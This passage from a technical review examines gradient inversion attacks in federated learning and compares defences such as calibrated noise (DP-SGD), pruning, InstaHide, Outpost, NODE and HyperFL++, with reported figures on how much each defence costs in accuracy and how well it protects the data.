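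### Whether 15 dB identifies anyone

At 15 dB, the typical error is about 18% of the brightness range. A plain grey square scores 10.8 dB if pixel values are evenly spread, which is higher than the attack's score at a variance of 0.1. At a variance of 0.01, the attack clearly does better than the grey square, but only about 1 dB better than GGL, which searches among the images that a generative network can produce. A generated face with roughly the right pose, colouring and background might score about as well.

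A score of 15 dB is therefore probably not enough to identify a stranger. At a variance of 0.001, the typical error is about 6%, and identification seems much more likely. But PSNR is not a reliable measure of identifiability, because a few small details can be enough to identify a face, as with the licence plate. A direct test would run face-recognition software on the reconstructions, or ask people to pick the victim from a line-up. Meng and colleagues report only measures of image similarity.

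It is also hard to tell how much of the recovered picture comes from the gradient. A diffusion model trained on faces tends to draw a convincing face whatever gradient it gets, so sharp eyes or a distinct mouth may belong to nobody in the victim's training data. Meng and colleagues say their attack works without knowing what kind of data the victim has, and without noise it recovered other subjects. But its score on the same network fell from 41.1 dB for faces to 26.0 dB for LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 27.4 dB for ImageNet. They report results with noise only for faces. More noise makes an attacker rely more on the prior, so a face model would probably do even worse on noisy gradients from other subjects.

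Running the attack on pure noise would separate the two contributions, because the drop in score would measure what the gradient leaked. Bourne and Allison's ratio, which compares the attacker's error with that of a guess made from general knowledge, serves the same purpose.

### Denoising after the attack

*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) cleans up the reconstructed images after an existing attack has finished. The attacker first runs that attack on public images, then trains a denoiser on pairs of flawed reconstructions and originals. This approach failed at noise levels far below those in the 2019 test.

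The underlying attack was the Cocktail Party Attack, which separates the mixture of inputs in a fully connected layer's gradient. Carletti and colleagues tested it on a pretrained network with batches of eight ImageNet photographs. They scored the results with DreamSim, which is designed to match human judgements of similarity and gives lower scores to closer matches. With noise of standard deviation 0.0001, denoising improved the score from 0.73 to 0.61. At 0.001, it improved the score only from 0.87 to 0.84, and PSNR got slightly worse. A standard deviation of 0.001 is a variance of 0.000001, which is a hundredth of the smallest variance Zhu and colleagues tried.

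Carletti and colleagues say that a denoiser can restore details only if the underlying attack leaves something recognisable. This limits their method but not attackers in general, because the underlying attack may have discarded information that was still in the gradient. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by training their attack directly on gradients. The pretrained network probably also made the noise more effective, since gradients tend to be smaller after training.

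Denoising worked much better against compression. Carletti and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each defence and tested them on faces. The test used a different underlying attack, and participants trained for several passes before sending an update. When participants sent only the largest 5% of entries, denoising improved the attack's DreamSim score from 0.59 to 0.30. The score was also 0.30 with no defence, so pruning gave no protection against this attacker. Rounding the entries to three bits protected the data better, with a score of 0.53 after denoising.

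DreamSim matters because the usual measures can be misleading. On ImageNet photographs without noise, scores on LPIPS, another measure meant to reflect human perception, got worse after denoising, although the images looked more like the originals. A test that relied on LPIPS alone could have missed the improvement in the attack.

### Where strong noise stopped the attack

Many developers now adapt a large pretrained model by freezing it and training small added matrices, a method called low-rank adaptation. Participants then share gradients only for the parts they train. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), Badiya, Manna and colleagues attacked vision transformers adapted this way. In a typical setting, the gradient had about 3.5 million entries, compared with 21 million for training the whole network.

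Images reconstructed from these smaller gradients often had the right patches in the wrong places. Badiya's team fixed this by having the server add trainable position parameters to each layer. The gradients of these parameters help show where each patch belongs. With a generative network as the prior, this raised the average score on single CIFAR-10 images from 15.8 to 25.9 dB. A server that alters the architecture to make gradients more revealing is better described as malicious, although the team calls it honest-but-curious because the change does not reduce the model's accuracy.

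Even with this advantage, the attack failed under strong noise. Its SSIM was 0.79 without a defence, 0.31 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and 0.03 with noise of 0.1, so almost none of the image's structure survived the strongest noise. Clipping the gradient to a length of 4 had little effect (SSIM 0.77), as expected, because the attack compares only directions. When the team combined the two defences, they added the noise before clipping. A privacy proof for DP-SGD requires clipping first, so this noise has no guarantee either.

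Badiya and colleagues conclude that strong noise is effective against reconstruction but lowers accuracy. Their experiment supports this for the attack they ran, which had a strong prior but did not adjust for noise. They leave adaptive attackers to future work. *ARES* (2026), another attack paper, also describes gradient noise as an effective defense that makes the model less useful.

Other recent attacks do adjust for noise. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) divide each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives a mixture of the inputs in the batch. They use these mixtures to narrow the search for the inputs themselves. Dividing by a small bias gradient magnifies the noise, so they weight each neuron by the square of its bias gradient. A neuron with a bias gradient of 0.3 counts 100 times as much as one with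 0.03, whose estimate has ten times the error.

Noise also hides the batch size, which an attacker can usually read from a clean gradient. Bouros and Liavas found that overestimating the batch size somewhat usually didn't harm the attack and sometimes improved it, provided the attacker could recognise and discard the extra images. They also say that TIGER, a text attack that combines information from several transformer layers, is more robust to noise than earlier methods. Combining layers should help for the same reason as averaging over many neurons.

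### Refuting a noise level

A successful attack can disprove the claim that a given noise level is safe. Noise with a variance of 0.01 stopped DLG in 2019, but *Learning To Invert* and the attack of Balunović and colleagues recovered much of the image at that level. Noise at that level is therefore not a reliable defense for single-image gradients from small networks, though these results don't show that it fails for every model.

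A failed attack doesn't prove that a noise level protects the training data. The evidence for protection gets stronger as more attacks fail, especially if the attackers know the defence and have data like the victim's, but only a proof can rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

For low-rank adaptation, an obvious next test would be to train a network on noisy gradients, as Wu and colleagues did. Size should not prevent this, since the low-rank gradients have only 3.5 million entries. For BERT, Wu and colleagues reduced 86 million entries to about 860,000 inputs for the attack network by randomly assigning the entries to groups and summing each group. Recovering images despite noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would overturn the 2026 result. If the attack failed, the case for noise in this setting would be stronger but still unproven.

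## How much accuracy calibrated noise costs

Calibrated noise provides a provable privacy guarantee but makes models less accurate. Since 2019, the loss of accuracy has shrunk sharply for models pretrained on good public data, though it is still large for models trained from scratch.

### Clipping, noise and batch size

DP-SGD loses accuracy because it clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. Clipping can distort the average gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter, and three examples give it gradients of 4, −1 and −1, which average about 0.67. A clipping limit of 1 reduces the first gradient to 1 and changes the average to about −0.33, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction.

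A high limit C avoids this distortion but needs more noise, since the noise is proportional to C. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier experiments got near-optimal results with a wide range of low limits, as long as the learning rate was adjusted to match. This suggests that noise reduces accuracy more than clipping does.

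For a model with p parameters, the noise has a typical length of σC√p, where σ is the noise multiplier and C is the maximum length of a clipped gradient. With a million parameters and a σ of 1, the noise is 1,000 times as long as the longest gradient a single example can contribute. But DP-SGD adds this noise once per batch and then divides by the batch size, so larger batches reduce it. The table shows the calculation for C = 1, where the average gradient can't be longer than 1.

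| Batch size | Standard deviation of noise per entry | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

But larger batches use each example more often, so keeping the same epsilon requires a larger σ or fewer steps. With 50,000 photographs, a batch of 100 includes a given photograph in one step out of 500, and a batch of 10,000 in one step out of five. At some batch size, σ has to rise as fast as the batch, and the noise in the average gradient stops falling. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this batch size grows roughly as N√(ε/T), where N is the number of examples and T the number of steps. Taken as an exact formula, that gives about 2,800 for 50,000 photographs, an epsilon of 8 and 2,500 steps. De and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this fairly well.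 They recommend batches of about 2,048 when computing power is limited, although accuracy kept rising up to 16,384.

Federated learning loses much of this benefit if each phone has to hide its own update from the server. The image and language results below come from training in which one party holds all the data and adds noise once per batch, so they are closer to a best case for federated learning.

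### Better features

Noise grows with the number of parameters, which favors small networks, but Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, found that size mattered less than expected. They passed each image through ScatterNet, a fixed set of wave-shaped filters, and trained a classifier on the output. Because the filters are not learned from the data, they reveal nothing about it. On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 3, a small network trained on these features reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for a network trained privately on raw pixels. On handwritten digits, their simplest classifier was more accurate than the competing network despite having more parameters (about 40,000 against 26,000).

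Handcrafted features helped mainly because models using them learned faster at low learning rates. Noisy training needs small steps so that the noise can average out, and the best learning rate was about ten times lower than without noise. At that low rate, models learned about equally well with and without noise.

Handcrafted features limit accuracy, however, and a simple classifier trained on them without privacy reached only 71.1%. Tramèr and Boneh found two ways to do better. One was to collect about ten times as much private data, which is rarely possible in medicine. The other was to learn the features from public images, which gave 92.7% accuracy at an epsilon of 2, compared with 95% without privacy.

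### Large batches and pre-training

De and colleagues showed that large networks could also do well without public data. At an epsilon of 8, their 40-layer network started at 50.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images. Ordinary batch normalisation combines information from different images, which breaks the privacy proof, so they rescaled values within each image instead. This raised accuracy to 66.3%. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised it to 70.0%.

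Averaging the gradients of 16 altered copies of each photograph, such as crops and mirror images, also raised accuracy from 71.2% to 78.4%. Because they clipped the average, each photograph's total influence stayed within C, so using copies did not weaken the privacy guarantee. Their best network reached 81.4% on the test set, while the same design exceeds 95% when trained without privacy protection.

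Pre-training made a much larger difference on ImageNet. Training from scratch, De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at an epsilon of 8. After pre-training a network on four billion other images and privately training only its last layer, they reached 86.7%, 1.8 points below the same network without privacy.

The reported epsilon does not include the privacy lost in the trial runs that De and colleagues used to choose their settings, although those runs also used the private images. Private training is also slower, and in one test each update took about nine times as long as an ordinary one.

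Progress in training from scratch has been slower since then. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) gives 39.2% as the best known ImageNet result at an epsilon of 8, which is still poor. On CIFAR-10, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still uses De and colleagues' results as the benchmark for DP-SGD. Its method raises accuracy from 56.4% to 82.96% at an epsilon of 1 but protects only the images, which would be a serious gap if the labels were diagnoses.

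*Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) avoids noisy gradients by training a small network on privately generated synthetic data. It reports record accuracy among private methods on CIFAR-10 and on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue scans.

### Medical images

Public photographs are unusually good preparation for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because both datasets contain everyday objects. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) tested private training on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Techniques that had almost always helped on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on these medical images. A large model trained on public images and captions classified CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly without further training, but its AUC was only 0.59 on the X-rays and 0.51 on the retinal photographs (0.5 is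 equivalent to guessing).

The table compares results with and without privacy. Medical scores are AUCs and the others are accuracies.

| Task | Public pre-training | Epsilon | With privacy | Without privacy | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None (handcrafted features) | 3 | 67.0% | 71.1% | Tramèr and Boneh, 2020 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unlabelled ImageNet | 2 | 92.7% | 95% | Tramèr and Boneh, 2020 |
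| CIFAR-10 | None | 1 | 56.4% | over 95% | De and colleagues, 2022 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 8 | 81.4% | over 95% | De and colleagues, 2022 |
| ImageNet | 4 billion images | 0.5 | 83.8% | 88.5% | De and colleagues, 2022 |
| ImageNet | 4 billion images | 8 | 86.7% | 88.5% | De and colleagues, 2022 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 300 million images | 8 | 55.1% | 57.0% | De and colleagues, 2022 |
| CIFAR-10, small transformer | ImageNet | 8 | 92.5% | 97.2% | *DP-MicroAdam*, 2025 |
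| Chest X-rays | ImageNet | 8 | 0.826 | 0.876 | Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026 |
| Retinas | ImageNet | 1 | 0.693 | 0.836 | Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026 |
| Retinas | ImageNet | 8 | 0.808 | 0.836 | Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026 |

The drop in performance also depends on the baseline. On retinal images, the private network came within 0.03 of the same network trained without privacy. But the best non-private result that Mokhtari and colleagues list is 0.951, so a hospital that chose the private network over the best available model would give up 0.14.

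### Language models

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels to measure how private training scales. They tracked the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient when C is 1. This ratio is a better predictor than σ of how well a model learns, because it takes the batch size into account.

They found that private training favours small models and large amounts of text. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. At epsilons from 1 to 10, a good training run typically processes 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule without privacy is 20. Extra computing power also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the benefit mostly runs out after about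 10²⁰ operations, unless the developer finds more data or accepts a weaker guarantee.

Google used this approach to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, using a σ of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. By the earlier formula, the noise in the average gradient was about 4% as long as the clipping limit, whereas with a batch of 100 it would have been almost 200 times as long. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 per parameter.

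Even so, the model scores well below current models of its size. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3, a newer Google model trained without privacy protection, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
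| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training probably doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

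The team tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued them correctly. They detected no memorised text, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorised some. However, the privacy guarantee covers sequences, not people or documents. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the epsilons for seven copies add up to 14.

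Benchmarks can also miss some of the damage. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, the private model, were correct, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model that had twice as many parameters and was trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was trained before the Wikipedia articles existed. VaultGemma often filled gaps in its knowledge with false statements.

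Privately fine-tuning an existing model reduced accuracy less. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on new science articles, the share of correct claims was 53.5% at an epsilon of 8 and 56.1% without privacy. The noise did not significantly affect what the model had learned in its original training.

### Private training in Google's keyboard

In 2018, Google trained Gboard's search suggestions without differential privacy or secure aggregation, but *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes twenty keyboard models trained with formal privacy guarantees. These models predict the next word, suggest ways to finish a phrase and re-rank candidate words.

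DP-SGD's usual privacy calculation assumes that the trainer picks examples at random, but the server can use only whichever phones are available. Google therefore used DP-FTRL, which adds noise to running totals of the updates and doesn't need random sampling. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes combining differential privacy with secure aggregation.

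Twenty working models are good evidence that private federated learning can be useful enough for a real product. But keyboards are a favourable case, because the models are small, millions of people supply data, and a user can ignore a bad suggestion. A few hospitals training a diagnostic model have none of these advantages.

### Paying only to stop reconstruction

Developers who only need to prevent reconstruction could add less noise, because training with a larger epsilon can still prevent it. Hayes and colleagues argue that models then keep more of their accuracy.

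How much accuracy a weaker privacy guarantee recovers depends on the task. Raising epsilon from 1 to 8 increased De and colleagues' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 25 points when they trained from scratch. With the pre-trained ImageNet network, the same change added only 2.3 points, from 84.4% to 86.7%. A developer with good public data therefore gains little accuracy from weakening the guarantee.

Even a very weak privacy guarantee changes the best way to train a model. McKenna and colleagues write that an epsilon of 1,000 offers no meaningful formal protection against membership attacks, though earlier work had found even larger values effective against reconstruction. At 1,000, the best balance between model size and amount of training text was still closer to the balance at an epsilon of 1 than to the balance in ordinary training.

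The main objection is that membership in the training data can itself be the secret. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV, finding out that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis. In federated learning, the server usually knows which phones took part, so it may be impossible to hide a person's participation from it. But the server could also try to find out whether a particular photograph or document is on the phone, and noise chosen only to prevent reconstruction might not stop this kind of membership attack.

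Using less noise seems reasonable for ordinary photographs on a social network whose membership is public, but it is much harder to justify for medical records, or for messages that an attacker might already have and want to trace.

### Who bears the loss

Rare groups probably lose the most accuracy. Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples, with C and σ both equal to 1. A group that makes up half the batch can push the total gradient up to 500 units in a direction that helps it, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 1. A group that makes up 0.1% of the data contributes one example per batch on average, so its push is no larger than the noise. The noise averages out over many steps, but epsilon limits how many steps training can take.

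Clipping adds to the problem. If the model does badly on a rare group, that group's gradients tend to be long, so clipping shortens them more. De and colleagues cite several studies in which private training reduced accuracy for under-represented groups, and advise checking such models carefully before use.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar effect with rare facts. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At an epsilon of 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times. The test used only five facts at each frequency, and a larger dataset would dilute the noise more, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

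Overall accuracy can hide this kind of loss. In *Differential Privacy* (2025), the accuracy of a small network that distinguished hot dogs from other things fell only from 58.4% to 56.2% at an epsilon of 8, but the network then recognised just 34% of the hot dogs. For a model that detects a disease, missing two thirds of the cases would matter far more than the two-point drop in accuracy.

Unusual records tend to be the easiest to reconstruct, and noise strong enough to hide them also makes it hard for the model to learn from them. The model may therefore be least useful to the people who would benefit most from privacy.

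### Whether 31 points is still realistic

The 31-point drop in accuracy reported in 2019 is no longer a good general estimate. That test left a CIFAR-100 model with 45.3% accuracy. With pre-training on ImageNet, De and colleagues reached 70.3% on the same dataset at an epsilon of 1 and 81.8% at an epsilon of 8, and *DP-MicroAdam* raised the result at 8 to 83.6%. Much of the improvement comes from pre-training, which would also help a model trained without privacy protection.

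Without public data, noise can still reduce accuracy as much as it did in 2019. On CIFAR-10, De and colleagues' models lost about 14 points of accuracy at an epsilon of 8 and almost 39 at an epsilon of 1. CIFAR-100 is harder, so the loss there could well be greater.

The noise tested in Deep Leakage from Gradients also came without a privacy guarantee, so it may have reduced accuracy more than calibrated noise would, and protected the data less. A fair test would train the same network with both kinds of noise and run the same attacks on each. Huang and colleagues left DP-SGD out of their comparison of defences because most versions of it for photographs relied on pre-training, which the other defences did not need.

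The results of Mokhtari and colleagues suggest an AUC loss of about 0.03 to 0.05 at an epsilon of 8 for hospitals with tens of thousands of scans and a suitable pre-trained network. This estimate assumes the hospitals add noise once to a large combined batch. If each hospital had to protect its patients from the server separately, the loss would probably be larger, especially for hospitals with few patients.

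## Pruning, targeted noise and encryption as alternatives

For participants who want to keep their training setup unchanged, Zhu and colleagues preferred gradient pruning to noise. Pruning sets the smallest entries of a gradient to zero before the participant sends it. Other researchers have since tried blending the training images, adding noise only where the leak is worst, and encrypting the updates. If one of these protects the data with fewer drawbacks, participants may not need ordinary noise.

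### Pruning and low precision in 2019

Zhu and colleagues pruned between 1% and 70% of the gradient entries and ran their attack on what was left. Pruning up to 10% had almost no effect. At 20% the recovered images had obvious flaws, and beyond that they were no longer recognisable. Earlier work on saving bandwidth had removed more than 99% of the entries without losing accuracy, so pruning seemed to offer protection with little loss of accuracy.

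Zhu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of a model trained on pruned gradients. The 99% figure comes from methods with error compensation, in which a participant stores the entries it removes and adds them to later gradients until the sums are large enough to send. Much of the removed information therefore still reaches the server, mixed with later gradients.

Huang and colleagues mistakenly give the 2019 pruning threshold as 70%. Zhu and colleagues put it at about 20%, and 70% was only the highest level they tested. The mistake makes the 2019 advice look more cautious than it was, but neither threshold has held up.

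The single-neuron example shows how pruning can fail. The neuron's gradient was (−0.06, −0.24, −0.15, −0.3), with the bias entry last. If the smallest entry by magnitude is pruned, dividing by the bias entry gives (0, 0.8, 0.5) instead of (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), so the attacker loses only the darkest pixel. Now suppose the layer has a second neuron with the same input and a δ ten times larger. Its four entries are also ten times larger, so pruning 50% of the layer's gradient removes only the first neuron's entries. The attacker can still recover the exact input from the second neuron's entries.

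DLG also does badly on pruned gradients because it tries to match the zeros, which a better attack can simply ignore.

Zhu and colleagues also tried rounding the gradient entries to two 16-bit formats. Accuracy with the standard format was 76.1%, compared with 76.3% without a defence, but neither format stopped the attack. Both formats keep every entry within about 0.4% of its original value, except for extremely small values, so the attacker loses very little information.

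Rounding gradients to 8-bit integers stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 53.7%, which is still about eight points higher than with the weakest Gaussian noise that worked. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, every entry within about 0.004 of zero becomes zero, so coarse rounding also prunes the gradient. The protection may not extend to other attacks, since Wu and colleagues later recovered images from just the signs of the entries, which take up one bit each.

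### Pruning, MixUp and InstaHide

Huang and colleagues compared pruning with two methods that disguise the images before training. MixUp blends each private image with k − 1 others, using random weights that sum to one. InstaHide does the same and then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixels, so the result looks like noise to a person. Huang's team used a weaker version of InstaHide that blends private images only with each other.

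They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked 50 images with a version of the attack by Geiping and colleagues. They gave the attacker the labels and some internal statistics of each batch, which a real server might not have. The table shows LPIPS scores, where a higher score means a worse reconstruction and so better protection.

| Defence | Accuracy | Average LPIPS, single image | Average LPIPS, batch of 32 | LPIPS of best reconstruction, batch of 32 |
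|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Pruning 70% | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Pruning 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pruning 99% | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Pruning 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| MixUp, k = 4 | 92.3% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| MixUp, k = 6 | 90.4% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| InstaHide, k = 4 | 90.0% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| InstaHide, k = 6 | 88.2% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
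| InstaHide, k = 4, and pruning 90% | 86.1% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The images were still recognisable after pruning 90% of the entries. Huang and colleagues concluded that pruning 99.9% might be safe, but this lowered accuracy by almost ten points. They do not mention error compensation, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding that compression can be harmless, but it does show that simply discarding entries can lower accuracy.

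MixUp alone gave little protection. InstaHide did better, although the outlines of some images were still faintly visible. Combining InstaHide with 90% pruning made the images in a batch of 32 almost unrecognisable, but lowered accuracy by about seven points.

The comparison may make pruning look more effective than it is. With batches of 16, the average LPIPS score was 0.34 for MixUp with k = 4 and 0.45 with no defence, which would mean that MixUp made the leak worse. This is probably because the attacker used gradients from 20 passes through the data against MixUp and InstaHide, and so saw each private image in several blends. The attacker used only a single gradient against pruning. A server that collected pruned gradients over 20 passes would probably see different entries each time and could reconstruct more of the image.

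InstaHide also makes the known attack much slower, because the attacker has to work out which blends contain the same private image. Huang and colleagues estimated that recovering one image on a graphics processor takes 15 minutes without a defence. With InstaHide, they estimated that it takes about 930 hours if the participant has 5,000 images and 4.2 million hours if the participant has 500,000. These estimates are for one attack, and a better way of matching the blends could reduce them sharply.

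Huang and colleagues did not test noise, but *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) compares it with pruning. The researchers ran four attacks against each defence and kept the best result. Strong noise and heavy pruning both caused large reconstruction errors, but noise raised the model's final training loss much more. With 99% pruning, images reconstructed from batches of four were almost unrecognisable. This supports the preference for pruning in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, at least against those four attacks.

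Later attacks have recovered images despite heavy pruning. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang pruned 90% of the gradient entries on CIFAR-10, which lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 89.7%. DLG's SSIM score fell from 0.38 to 0.03, but CI-Net, an attack that searches for an image with a large generative network, still scored 0.85, compared with 0.99 without pruning. *Learning To Invert* recovered much of the image even after 99% pruning. Pruning often reduces accuracy less than noise does, but it is just as much a trial-and-error defence.

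Some tests of alternatives provide very little evidence. Zheng (2021), in *Dropout against Deep Leakage from Gradients*, added a dropout layer, which zeroes random values. The typical error of the reconstructions rose from 0.533 to 0.612. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey square would usually have an error below 0.3, so the attack had already failed without the defence. The attacker could also still read the label with dropout in place. Zheng concluded that dropout was not a final solution and that cryptography was safer.

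### Noise aimed at the leak

Adding equal noise to every gradient entry is wasteful if only a few entries reveal much. Suppose an attacker wants to recover one number from a gradient with 100 entries. When that number rises by 1, the first entry also rises by 1, but each of the others rises by only 0.01. Noise with a variance of 0.01 on every entry leaves the attacker with a typical error of about 0.1. If the participant keeps the total variance the same but puts half of it on the first entry and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the typical error rises to about 0.5.

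In *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024), Chen, Gürsoy and Lei derive a lower bound on the reconstruction error that does not depend on a particular attack, and use it to improve both noise and pruning. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported the method. But they acknowledge that the bound takes a lot of computation to calculate and is not tight, so the noise that is optimal under the bound may not be the best against real attackers.

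Wang and colleagues found that these attacks pose only a limited threat in production systems, so they designed Outpost, a defence that adds noise in only some training steps, and less often as a phone's local training goes on. The amount of noise in each layer depends on how widely the layer's weights vary, and Outpost uses a measure called Fisher information to choose which entries receive it. In the team's tests with two attacks on a small network, Outpost gave adequate protection with much better accuracy than competing defences.

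Other teams had less success with Outpost. Ren and Zhang found that it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61.7%, while images reconstructed by CI-Net still had an SSIM of 0.94. This test may be unfair, because their participants took only one training step per round and Outpost was designed for participants that take many. In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) found that Outpost barely affected accuracy on chest X-rays but didn't protect them either. An attack using a generative network scored 0.491 with Outpost and 0.486 without it.

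Jiang and colleagues' own defence adds noise to the training images instead of the gradients. Each participant uses a generative network to simulate an attack, then adds the most noise to the parts of the image that the network reproduces best and less to areas that the classifier relies on. On chest X-rays, this lowered the SSIM of the generative attack's reconstructions from 0.486 to 0.286. Against an attack that searches pixel by pixel, SSIM fell from 0.531 to 0.384, but PSNR stayed at about 17 dB.

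They also measured how often the training image most similar to a reconstruction was the one the attacker had tried to recover. This reflects whether a patient can be identified more directly than a similarity score does. The share was already low without a defence, at 1.9%, and fell to 0.6% with one.

Jiang and colleagues rely partly on secrecy, which weakens this defence. They write that the step that spreads the noise over the image is difficult to reverse unless the attacker knows the formula. An adaptive attacker would know it, and could train a network to remove the noise.

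### Two frameworks from November 2026

Ren and Zhang propose NODE, a defence that adds noise only at right angles to the gradient and scales it to the gradient's length. The cosine of the angle between the true gradient and the one the participant sends is therefore always α. At α = 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. The SSIM of CI-Net's reconstructions on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.08, and accuracy fell by only two points.

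Keeping the noise at right angles to the gradient probably contributes little to this result. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and in so many dimensions ordinary Gaussian noise is already almost at right angles to any given gradient. If the noise is ten times as long as the gradient, its component along the gradient is typically only about 0.3% of the gradient's length. Scaling the noise to the gradient probably matters much more, because the noise then shrinks as the gradients do, whereas fixed noise overwhelms them late in training.

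Adding noise at right angles to the gradient also creates a serious weakness. The dot product of the single-neuron gradient with itself is 0.1737, and its dot product with the noisy version is still exactly 0.1737, whatever the noise. An attacker with a list of candidate images can therefore compute each candidate's gradient and check whether its dot product with the noisy gradient equals its dot product with itself. The two values match for the right image, apart from rounding, and almost certainly differ for a wrong one.

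Ren and Zhang state that NODE has the same differential privacy guarantee as DP-SGD under certain conditions. The check rules this out, because differential privacy limits how confidently anyone can tell whether a known image was in the data. The low SSIM scores they report are still evidence that NODE hinders attackers who have no candidate images, but they tested it against only five existing attacks.

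*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HyperFL++, a defense that adds no noise. Each participant has a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network, and shares only the hypernetwork's parameters. Participants keep private the final classifier and the list of numbers from which the hypernetwork generates the rest of the model. On single CIFAR-10 images, HyperFL++ reduced the reconstruction quality of the attack by Geiping and colleagues from 16.2 dB to 8.3 dB. Three differentially private methods at an epsilon of 4 gave about the same protection, but with 20 participants the best of them reached 52.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for HyperFL++.

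The team argues that an attacker can't match the gradient without the private components, and that guessing them together with the image is practically impossible because there are too many unknowns. This is plausible but unproven, and the team did not try guessing both together. An attacker might also simulate many participants with different private components and train a network to invert their updates, much as Wu and colleagues did with noise.

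The next table shows how each defence affected the model's performance. The figures for Outpost come from Ren and Zhang. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Defence | Task | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpost | CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 61.7% |
| Outpost | Chest X-rays | 91.2% | 87.9% |
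| Shadow defence | Chest X-rays | F1 0.978 | F1 0.967 |
| Shadow defence | Retinas | F1 0.870 | F1 0.861 |
| Shadow defence | Faces | F1 0.916 | F1 0.791 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| HyperFL++, 20 participants | CIFAR-10 | 70.0% | 71.8% |
| HyperFL++, 100 participants | CIFAR-10 | 76.2% | 74.8% |

HyperFL++ gained accuracy with 20 participants, but earlier hypernetwork methods also gained accuracy in the same tests without protecting the images, so the gain doesn't mean that privacy improves accuracy. Each participant's images came mostly from a few classes. A private classifier can adapt to those classes, while ordinary federated averaging gives everyone the same model.

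The shadow defence lowered F1 by 0.125 on faces because the noise damages features that the classifier needs to tell people apart. Targeted noise works best when the sensitive parts of an image are different from the parts the classifier needs.

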